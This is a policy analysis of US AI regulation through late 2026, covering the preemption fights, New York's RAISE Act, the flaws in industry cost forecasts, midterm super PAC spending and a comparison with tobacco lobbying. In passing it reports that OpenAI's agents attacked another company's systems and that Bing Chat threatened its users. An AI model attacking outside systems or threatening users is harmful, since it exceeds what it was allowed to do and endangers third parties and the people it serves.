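People disagreed about what states could still do under the moratorium. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, said states could still act against harms such as discrimination. According to a critique on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, the moratorium would shield AI companies from "all accountability under state law".

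Senator Ted Cruz introduced a similar provision in the Senate, without the House version's exemption for criminal laws. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on what a budget bill may contain, raised concerns, so Cruz tied the ban more closely to federal grants for broadband. The Center for American Progress (2025), a progressive think tank, objected that the revised text still banned state AI rules outright. It thought states could lose access to the whole $42.5 billion broadband programme, not just the $500 million the bill would add.

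On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The count overstates opposition to preemption because Cruz himself voted for removal once it was clear the provision would fail.

### Executive action and the bills that followed

By late 2025, President Trump, Cruz and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce were backing another attempt at preemption, through either the annual defence bill or an executive order (S&P Global, 2025). On 11 December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband funding. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, objected that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Even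 if he is right, the order could still deter states from regulating AI.

Colorado may be an example. Its 2024 law required companies to check for discrimination when they used AI for important decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker law based mainly on notices to consumers. The lawsuits don't fully explain the change, because Polis had called a special session in August 2025 to settle the dispute (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough*, 2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted.

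Utah Republican Doug Fiefia's HB 286 would have required frontier AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House told the state's Senate leader in February that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent but failed in the Senate.

Supporters of preemption in Congress moved from a ten-year ban to narrower plans. In January 2026, Americans for Prosperity's *Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) asked for a temporary override of "certain" state laws while Congress wrote a national framework. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers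 of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It covers only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and enforce their general laws.

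The effect of a federal rule on state law depends largely on whether the rule is a ceiling or a floor. Suppose Congress requires developers to report a safety incident within 15 days and a state requires it within three. A federal ceiling would void the state's deadline, while a floor would leave it in force and override only weaker ones. The 2025 moratorium would have made the state's deadline unenforceable without setting a federal one.

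### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Alex Bores, a Manhattan Democrat, sponsored the bill in the state Assembly. The first version resembled SB 1047 in barring developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and in allowing penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeated violations.

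Opponents made economic claims about the bill while it awaited the governor's signature. In an article for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw and Richards (2025) wrote that it "aims to hamper AI investment", but did not support this claim about its sponsors' motives. According to S&P Global, policy experts at Engine, which represents start-ups, said the bill's audit and transparency requirements would make it harder for start-ups to build AI products. The App Association, a trade group, predicted that state AI laws in general would impose heavy costs on small businesses, but conceded that "the full economic impact remains uncertain".

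Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments brought it close to California's SB 53. They removed the ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and limited the main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A small start-up therefore has no direct duties under the law, although it may buy its AI from a company that does. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

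### How far the state laws conflict

New York copied much of its law from California's, so the laws written specifically for frontier developers differ less than the word "patchwork" suggests. Utah's failed bill followed the same pattern.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Utah, HB 286 (failed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
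| Main duties apply to | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue of at least $500 million |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Child protection plan | No | No | Yes, for large chatbots |

A developer can meet all three reporting deadlines by using the shortest one that applies. None of the duties in the table forbids something another state requires. Developers would still have to deal with several agencies and slightly different definitions of an incident, which adds work and expense.

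The number of state laws is a poor measure of the compliance burden, because the cost depends on how much the laws overlap. Take a hypothetical developer with $500 million in annual revenue that spends $2 million a year complying with one state's law. If ten states adopt nearly identical laws and each one after the first adds $200,000, the total is $3.8 million, or 0.76 per cent of revenue. If each state's law requires separate work, the total is $20 million, or 4 per cent.

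Industry has better examples of the patchwork problem outside the frontier laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December 2026 debate at which CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify a user's age while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. A company can't resolve that conflict by following the stricter rule. Schruers also warned that states might define AI products differently and that small firms might withdraw from difficult states. The FRONTIER Act would do little about these problems because it mostly leaves rules for users of AI and for child safety in place.

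### How the patchwork estimates were calculated

CCIA published the largest cost estimate in November 2025, when Congress was considering adding preemption to the defence bill. It claimed that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue.

The tax figure is based on *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), a forecast for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Arnon estimated that AI would make the US economy 1.5 per cent larger by 2035. CCIA converted this into about $3.2 trillion of extra output over ten years and counted 17.3 per cent of it as tax.

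Arnon compared an economy with AI to one without it. CCIA treated the same gap as the effect of preemption, which assumes that state laws would eliminate the entire benefit of AI for ten years. Yet CCIA itself wrote only that adoption would "likely slow significantly". If state laws prevented a tenth of the gain, the lost tax revenue would be $56 billion. Arnon also estimated, very preliminarily, that AI as a whole might reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the decade, which is less than CCIA attributed to preemption alone.

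The remaining $39 billion comes from cheaper government contracts. CCIA took a survey result that AI tools make workers 15 per cent more productive and assumed, without offering evidence, that uniform rules would raise adoption at professional services firms by 20 per cent. It multiplied the two to get a 3 per cent saving on $1.3 trillion of contracts.

Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the total at up to $269 billion. The later figure is more than twice as high, even though CCIA had lowered the assumed productivity gain from 25 to 15 per cent. The increase came from a different forecast of AI's benefits and a different way of adding them up, not from new evidence about what state laws do. CCIA published both estimates under its own name, which made its interest clear, but its method could not have produced a result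 in which preemption cost the treasury money.

The Chamber of Commerce's figure rests on an assumption from a study of Florida. Crenshaw and Richards warned that applying Colorado's rules nationwide could lead to the loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030. They based this on a 1 per cent fall in productivity, which they said the Common Sense Institute, a free-market think tank in Colorado, "projects" for that state. But the Common Sense Institute (2025) had taken the 1 per cent from the James Madison Institute's Florida study, and both institutes described it as only an assumption.

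The results are also hard to reconcile. The Florida study predicted that the state would lose $38 billion a year, nearly 2 per cent of its output. A loss of 2 per cent for the whole country would be about $600 billion, more than ten times the Chamber's figure. The two groups used different economic models, and the Florida study added a separate loss of worker efficiency, but readers can't trust either number much when the same starting point leads to such different answers.

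The Common Sense Institute's other headline figures, $5.5 billion in lost GDP and 30,359 lost jobs, rest on the venture capital studies of Europe's GDPR. The institute first assumed that Colorado's venture investment would fall by about 40 per cent, and estimated a loss of $143 million and 764 jobs in 2030. It then assumed the same percentage fall in the whole technology sector's contribution to growth, which made the loss nearly 40 times larger. The GDPR studies measured investment in young firms and do not support that step. A few weeks after Colorado replaced the law, an opinion article in The Colorado Sun, *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), still cited the $5.5 billion and 30,000 jobs as a lesson for Congress.

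Complying with Colorado's original law may still have been expensive. It required yearly impact assessments, notices and a way to appeal, and covered many ordinary employers as well as AI developers. A better estimate would start from those duties and the number of firms subject to them. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* discusses one such attempt, an official assessment of California's new privacy rules by university and consulting economists. The Chamber cites it for a cost of more than half a billion dollars, which is large for one state but a small fraction of the totals in the national forecasts.

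### Whether state rules would help China

Companies also argue that fifty sets of rules would slow AI development and hand an edge to China, as Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, reports. The Americans for Prosperity letter likewise called fragmentation a threat to national security. The argument needs several steps, and the evidence for most of them is thin:

1. State laws slow American developers noticeably.
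2. Chinese developers do not carry a similar burden.
3. The slowdown is large enough to matter against the American lead.
4. Preemption removes it.

Nobody has published a measurement of how much a frontier safety law slows a developer. *Congress Shouldn't Cut States off at the Knees*, an article on the New York State Senate's website, calls the costs "trivial for trillion dollar companies" and criticizes opponents for not estimating them. The article gives no estimate either, but SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act mainly require developers to publish plans and report incidents, which seems unlikely to delay research for long.

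The same article points out that China has more national AI regulation than the United States and has been catching up anyway. This weakens the claim that regulation decides the race, but it does not show that the Chinese rules are equally costly, because a government can enforce strict rules leniently for companies it favours.

A law's effect on the American lead over China depends on what it delays. Suppose the lead is six months. A law that postpones every release by two weeks but leaves research alone would reduce it once, to five and a half months. A law that slows American research by 10 per cent would reduce it by more than a month every year and eliminate it in five years. A requirement to publish a safety plan is like the first law. Strict licensing or unlimited liability might be closer to the second.

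Preemption would remove the cost of following several state laws, but a strict national law could slow American companies as much as a strict state one. The China argument is therefore a better argument against strict rules in general than for setting them at the federal level.

Other policies affect the race more directly. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then. That many chips would help Chinese companies train models, whereas an American reporting duty could help them only by slowing their competitors.

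The argument is more plausible for broad laws like Colorado's first one. If such laws discouraged hospitals, banks and factories from using AI, the United States could fall behind in adopting it even if American developers stayed ahead.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

In August 2025, investors and technology executives launched a super PAC, Leading the Future, to push for one federal law in place of state rules. Super PACs can spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave $25 million. The group's first major target was Bores, who was running for Congress.

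Leading the Future's committee for Democratic races spent more than $8 million against Bores, and Public First, a rival group that supports stricter AI rules, spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the June 2026 primary to Micah Lasher. The industry's money may have helped defeat him, but Public First outspent it, and many other factors affect a primary result. One advertisement attacked his earlier job at Palantir, whose software immigration officers use, so the result doesn't show what voters thought of the RAISE Act.

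Leading the Future gained little in policy. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Lasher later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Brockman dropped a second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October.

The spending could still have deterred other legislators. A legislator who has watched a colleague face $8 million of hostile advertising may decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and that decision would not show up in the election results.

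### The money and the November results

Public First's political arm raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Stan reports that Anthropic restricted its contribution to policy education. The main totals after the election come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*:

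| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

Leading the Future's fundraising total is uncertain. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the group claimed $125 million for the second half of 2025, but its main committee's official filing showed $50.3 million. The network also includes other committees and a non-profit arm that does not have to name its donors, which may account for the difference.

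Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. A committee that backed only such candidates could win nearly every race without affecting any result. According to an analysis by The Intercept, reported by HR NEWS, the two largest AI networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries and put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general elections.

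Leading the Future's network lost a large late bet in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. A linked committee spent between $4 million and $5 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. Public First called the result "a crushing blow" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First's own winners included Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. But Democrats did well across the country, so AI money cannot explain all of these wins and losses.

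Based on federal filings up to 6 November, Gage counted $44.4 million in spending by groups that favour AI safety rules or criticise the industry, and $27.9 million by the "pro-innovation" side. The count covers only independent spending for or against federal candidates, which is probably why its totals are lower than those in the table. The critics' lead looks weaker when other spending is included. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave a total of $116 million during the campaign, mainly to Republicans. Meta ran its own committees for state elections, with a planned budget of $65 million, and a count of federal races would miss most of that.

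Many of the super PACs' advertisements did not mention AI, but two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said that AI would do society more harm than good. In the same poll, 56 per cent called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. Some complaints about data centres concern electricity bills, so the 56 per cent figure does not measure support for frontier safety laws.

Winning candidates may also disappoint their sponsors. Leading the Future's network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and endorsed state AI rules that the network's funders opposed.

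### A divided industry

The companies that build frontier AI did not share one position on preemption. Anthropic had supported SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support for the amended RAISE Act while asking for a federal law. At the same time, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a leading donor to the campaign against the act's sponsor. He gave the money personally, so the company's statement was not necessarily insincere, but a legislator could reasonably wonder whether the statement or the donations better reflected OpenAI's position.

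On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). Its own agents had attacked another company's systems that July, which gave it a public reason to change its approach. It also had a commercial reason, since a large developer may prefer one binding national law to many state laws, much as DuPont preferred a treaty that bound its competitors. The call went against the industry's usual resistance, but its value depends on what the law would require and whether it would replace stricter state rules.

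Three weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit's report on the signing, *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), quotes Trump as calling it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. By mid-October a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, had held its first meeting and ordered work on a system for reporting incidents, according to Hashim and Irwin.

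The accord partly overlaps with the FRONTIER Act, including on outside audits. It could give companies practice at being audited or give Congress a reason to wait. The experiments on voluntary environmental programmes point to the second, but nobody has tested this for AI.

### The position in December 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would change the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause to set a minimum standard, so stricter state laws would remain in force. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues.

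This would give companies a national minimum but not the single rulebook they had asked for. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) asks whether industry would accept it, since a floor might leave the same patchwork in place. At the December debate, Schruers said he wanted a consistent national approach, not preemption "for its own sake." Butler replied that Congress could achieve this by matching the strongest state protections. Fiefia, whose bill the White House had opposed, objected even to a three-year override, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI." He plans to introduce the bill in Utah again.

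The bill has to start again when the new Congress meets in January. It will need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, four more than the Democrats have, and Trump could veto it. Leading the Future's own spokesman noted the 60-vote requirement after the election. Any bill to override the states faces the same obstacles. Until one passes, California's law remains in force and New York's takes effect on schedule, unless a court blocks them.

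## How far the comparison with tobacco holds for frontier AI

The comparison with tobacco is stronger for predictions of economic harm than for doubt about the dangers of AI. Opponents of AI rules have published cost forecasts with some of the same faults as those of the tobacco and oil industries. But cigarette companies became notorious mainly for denying a danger they had acknowledged in their own papers, and nobody has shown that an AI company has done the same.

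### The four tests applied to AI

The table sets three campaigns over AI rules beside four earlier ones.

| Campaign | Did private knowledge contradict public claims? | Did sponsors hide their funding? | Could the method have produced an unwelcome result? | Did the industry drop the claim when the facts came in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | Yes. Company papers recognised the link with cancer that executives denied. | Often. Philip Morris's "sound science" coalition did not advertise who had paid to create it. | Partly. Some grants did, but one researcher said he lost his funding as a result. | No. Denials continued long after the consensus of 1964. |
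| Smoking bans | Unclear. Sales data refuted the forecasts but cannot show what the companies believed. | Often. The Hong Kong forecast did not disclose its funding. | Rarely. Of 31 tobacco-funded studies, 29 reported losses. | No. The industry repeated the forecast in one place after another. |
| Climate | Yes, at Exxon. Its scientists projected warming accurately while its chief executive called the theory unproved. | Often. Speakers quoted economists without naming the oil lobby that had paid them. | No. The economists left out the damage a treaty would prevent. | No. Exxon's chief executive still questioned the causes of warming in 2013. |
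| CFCs | No sign of it, though the main history relied on DuPont's cooperation. | Mostly not, but the trade alliance's name obscured its purpose. | Yes. DuPont's own scientists found that growing production would damage the ozone layer. | Yes, after more than ten years. |
| EU AI Act | Unknown. No published document shows it. | Mostly not. Company heads signed the letter asking for a pause. | No. The €31 billion estimate counted only costs. | No. The figure reappeared in 2026, years after CEPS had explained the error. |
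| SB 1047 | Unknown. No published document shows it. | Partly. CalChamber promoted a study without mentioning that its affiliate had probably commissioned it. | No. Nothing in Encina's method could have led to a finding of no harm. | Untestable for costs. But CalChamber kept describing a "guarantee" that the final bill did not require. |
| Preemption | Unknown. No published document shows it. | Mostly not. CCIA used its own name, though one super PAC network has an arm that can hide its donors. | No. CCIA assumed that state laws would eliminate AI's whole economic benefit. | Too early. New York's law has not taken effect. |

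The three AI campaigns are most open to criticism for their methods, because they all relied on forecasts that could only show regulation imposing a cost. Their funding is less open to criticism, since most of the companies and trade associations campaigned openly.

The "unknown" entries are weak evidence of innocence. The same test applied to cigarettes in 1974, twenty years after the Frank Statement, would probably also have returned "unknown", because the important leak of company papers came in 1994. A dishonest AI company that no court has yet forced to open its files might look the same as an honest one, with no damaging documents made public.

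### The case for the comparison

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demands for more evidence can delay AI rules as they once delayed action on tobacco. Their main reason is that companies control much of the evidence a government would need. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft corrected the behaviour but never published a report on what had caused it. The tobacco company Brown & Williamson had likewise kept nicotine research from the Surgeon General's advisers, although anyone could see Bing Chat's threats.

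Selective disclosure is common among AI developers. In a 2024 index, 14 major developers averaged 31 per cent for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15 per cent for disclosing the effects of their models after release. These figures appear in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested when he vetoed SB 1047. A low score shows that a company has published little, but not that it is hiding a danger.

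Technology companies also pay for much of the research on AI. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues also cite a study by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, who found that a large majority of computer science academics had at some point worked for big technology companies or received funding from them.

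These ties could bias research, but they do not prove a funding effect. To find one, researchers would have to compare the conclusions of industry-funded and independent studies of AI risk, as Scollo and colleagues did for smoking bans. Casper and colleagues do not make this comparison. Companies that build AI can also be expected to publish research on it, whereas the cigarette makers' committee spent much of its money on subjects other than cigarettes.

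The third part of the argument concerns language. Casper and colleagues print three unattributed calls for more evidence before governments act, and invite readers to guess the sources. They come from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, Fred Singer's 1990 paper against climate action, and the letter from Lofgren and other members of Congress opposing SB 1047. The quotations closely resemble each other, but a sincere sceptic would ask for evidence in much the same words as a paid one. The doctor's demand was unreasonable because dozens of studies already linked smoking to lung cancer, whereas no comparable body of studies exists for AI catastrophes.

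### The case for a high standard of evidence

Casper and colleagues were partly answering the Institute for Advanced Study's *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), a statement by the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani and 16 others. Its signatories wrote that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet a high standard. They feared that major legislation could do more harm than good if legislators did not clearly understand the risks it was meant to address.

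SB 1047 partly supports this concern. If legislators had passed its spring draft, which included an unworkable requirement for an assurance before training, developers would have been bound by that clause until the legislature changed the law.

The signatories meant the high standard only for rules that commit a government heavily, and they also called for more transparency about how companies design and develop AI. Casper and colleagues object that the statement's recommendations are too vague. For example, the statement calls for a taxonomy of risks, but an existing public database of AI risks might already meet that goal, and the statement does not specify what else is needed. A company could exploit this vagueness because it could always claim that the evidence did not yet meet the standard.

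Casper and colleagues also accuse the signatories of hiding conflicts of interest. Five of the 17 had company ties they did not disclose in the statement. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded World Labs, Together.ai, Databricks, Anyscale or :probabl. The closest thing to a reply is a disclaimer added to the statement in October 2024, before the paper was published. It acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations and said they were expressing personal views, but did not name the companies.

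The criticism is fair, because a reader who knew about the ties might judge the argument differently. But the omission was much less serious than the tobacco industry's use of front groups. Casper and colleagues could name every company without leaked documents, and their charge does not cover 12 of the 17 signatories. They also thank Bommasani and another signatory for discussing the subject with them, so the two groups were not simply opponents.

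Their positions have since moved closer together. In 2025 all 17 signatories and three new co-authors published *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* in *Science* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025). They now stressed that policy should help produce evidence as well as follow it, and that disagreement among experts could prompt governments to speed up evidence-gathering. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, Bommasani said the aim was to avoid being "paralyzed" by a lack of good evidence. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a rule that restricts what developers may do.

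### Attempts to measure industry influence

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examines 100 news articles for signs of regulatory capture, in which a regulator or legislature serves an industry instead of the public. It defines 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies", and counts 249 instances. A University of Edinburgh press release, *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, says AI companies use techniques similar to those of "Big Tobacco".

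The count of 249 does not measure how common capture is. The researchers took 25 of the 100 articles from a collection they had built for its relevance to capture and the other 75 from Reuters, although the press release describes all 100 as coverage of four international events. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the researchers' own collection and only 3 per cent of the Reuters articles.

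Deciding what counted as capture also required a lot of judgement. Two researchers read each article separately. For 35 of the 100, they did not agree on a single mechanism and settled their differences by discussion. One of the most common categories, "elusion of law", included alleged breaches of copyright and privacy law, which may be serious but need not involve influence over a regulator.

The study has the same limitation as the tobacco researchers' Policy Dystopia Model, because it records arguments without assessing whether they are right. "Regulation stifles innovation" was the most common justification, appearing in 16 articles. Another category covered claims that legislators misunderstand the technology, and it could have included a16z's objection to SB 1047's shutdown clause, even though that objection was correct about the draft. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they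 cannot measure the extent of capture or connect any mechanism to a particular law.

Interviews suggest that companies' influence may begin before anyone drafts a law. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen said the industry influenced which subjects reached the agenda, and ten mentioned its influence over academic research. These are informed opinions, but they do not show how often such influence succeeds.

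*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines one channel of influence more directly, the written comments that anyone can send to a US agency considering a new rule. In theory, companies could use these comments to overwhelm officials with technical material that only the companies' own experts can assess, a tactic known as information capture. The researchers gathered 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used a language model to extract the sources cited in them.

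Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, compared with nearly ten in a university comment of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses did not clearly cite their own work more often than other organisations did. Of the 38 commenters who accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations, only ten were businesses.

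Tran and colleagues therefore found little sign that comments alone let businesses capture regulators. They also concluded that the lack of sources in business comments "conflicts deeply" with industry's calls for evidence-based policy. The second conclusion is less secure, partly because the business category includes companies that do not develop AI. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited about 1.7 times as many sources as businesses did. The researchers also excluded reports attached to comments, so they could have missed studies that companies had commissioned.

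The researchers counted citations but did not check whether each one supported the commenter's point, and could not test whether any comment changed a rule. A company that can present its evidence in a private meeting may also see no need to include it in a public comment. By contrast, earlier research on US tobacco rules, cited by Tran and colleagues, found that opponents relied more than supporters did on sources that lacked peer review or had conflicts of interest.

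### Differences between AI and tobacco

AI companies publish warnings about their own products, whereas cigarette companies told smokers in the Frank Statement that cigarettes were not injurious to health. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". The following month, Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google reported that one of its models had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks.

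A company would find it hard to deny a danger after publishing warnings about it, but outsiders still have to take much of the information on trust. The company usually chooses the tests, sets the threshold and decides how much to publish. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend "trust but verify", in which independent experts check what developers report.

Independent experts also share much of the uncertainty about AI. The California report draws on an international scientific review by 96 experts, which found clear evidence of harm from scams, sexual images made without consent, biased systems and breaches of privacy. Evidence on AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks and loss of human control was growing but still unclear. Some experts thought these dangers were decades away, while others thought harm to whole societies could come within months.

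Doubt about AI's better-documented harms is harder to defend than doubt about catastrophes, which can be honest. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, whom they identify as an adviser to a Stanford centre, as saying there "hasn't been massive evidence" of discrimination by AI. His claim is hard to reconcile with the international review, which counted bias among the risks with established evidence.

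There is also no archive of AI company papers showing that the companies privately knew what they publicly denied. This difference from tobacco could disappear if a court or whistleblower released such papers, or it could persist because companies avoid creating them. Casper and colleagues quote published legal advice warning businesses that an engineer's email about a dangerous design could help an opponent in court. British American Tobacco's lawyers advised against some research for the same reason.

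Birhane and colleagues recommend learning from tobacco control, including its calls for binding rules on contact between government and industry. But a rule as strict as Article 5.3 of the tobacco treaty would be hard to justify for AI at present, because no court has found that AI developers conspired to deceive the public, and regulators need technical information that only the developers have.

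### Two suspicions about the warnings

Some critics think AI companies have selfish reasons for warning about their own products. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, suspects that talk about AI's risks is a lobbying strategy. A company could warn of a distant catastrophe to draw attention away from discrimination or privacy breaches today, and to present itself as the only adviser with enough expertise. Tran and colleagues cite related work by Yew and Judge, who argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer governments towards voluntary standards that favour the companies.

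In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would shut out its rivals. Seeking regulations that shut out rivals is a familiar commercial strategy. DuPont, for example, expected only a few large companies to be able to make substitutes for CFCs.

AlgorithmWatch suspects that such warnings help companies avoid effective rules, while Sacks suspects that they help companies obtain strict ones. Both suspicions are hard to apply to the same warning, but the industry is divided over regulation, so some companies could be trying to avoid effective rules while others seek strict ones.

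A company's positions on legislation are better evidence of its motives than its warnings are. Anthropic supported SB 53, a binding law, which does not fit the idea that its warnings are only a way to avoid regulation. The law also exempts small developers from its main duties, so it does little to shut out start-ups, which weakens Sacks's accusation, at least for this law. Anthropic had earlier asked California to limit the penalties in SB 1047, which suggests that it did not simply want the strictest possible rules. It could still have wanted rules that were demanding for others and convenient for itself.

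Companies outside the AI industry, and other established interests, might also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists teachers' institutions, health care, law, finance and the media among the interests that AI could threaten. These groups might use a central AI regulator to protect themselves from competition, possibly by exaggerating risks instead of denying them.

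A warning can serve a company's interests and still be true. To find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, independent testing is better than arguing about the company's motives.

### The evidence dilemma and evidence-seeking policy

Governments that act before the evidence is strong may adopt useless or unnecessary rules, but if they wait, a sudden advance in AI may leave them too little time to prevent harm. The international review calls this the "evidence dilemma". Evidence-seeking policy is meant to reduce the problem by requiring companies to test, document and report before a government decides whether to restrict them.

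The value of such a policy depends on how much it costs and whether the information arrives in time. Suppose an AI disaster would cause $10 billion of harm, there is a 20 per cent chance that the danger is real, and a strict rule that prevents it would cost $3 billion. Adopting the rule now would prevent $2 billion of harm on average, for an average net loss of $1 billion. Now suppose a reporting duty costs $100 million and reveals whether the danger is real before any harm occurs, so the government can adopt the strict rule only if it is needed. There is then a 20 per cent chance of saving $7 billion, the harm prevented minus the cost of the rule. That is worth $1.4 billion on average, or $1.3 billion after paying for the reports. If the reports arrive after the disaster, the $100 million is wasted.

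Casper and colleagues distinguish rules that limit what developers may do from rules about how they work and what they record. They argue that weak evidence can justify delaying a limit, but is a reason to introduce a recording duty sooner. They propose 15 measures, including registering advanced models, outside risk assessments, reports on computing power and security, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine and partly adopted five, while the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute to study AI. California has since adopted several through SB 53.

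One unusual proposal would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. Together with mandatory documentation, this would reverse the incentive to leave dangers unrecorded, because a company that had written down little would look worse in court than a competitor that had studied the risk and acted on it.

Casper and colleagues dismiss the cost of some of these duties too quickly. They call the risk that a registration rule will create unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible". That may be true of registration, but the EU's chemicals law, REACH, was also largely an evidence-seeking rule that made companies supply safety data. Even researchers paid by its supporters expected the testing to cost billions of euros. GDPR likewise regulates how companies handle data more than what they may sell, and it seems to have hurt young firms. A threshold like SB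 53's avoids part of this problem by exempting small developers.

"Marginal risk" is the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do with older technology, such as a search engine. Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, argued in December 2024 that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk. The California report also recommends that legislators focus on marginal risk, but it treats the lack of clear evidence as a reason to require more information now.

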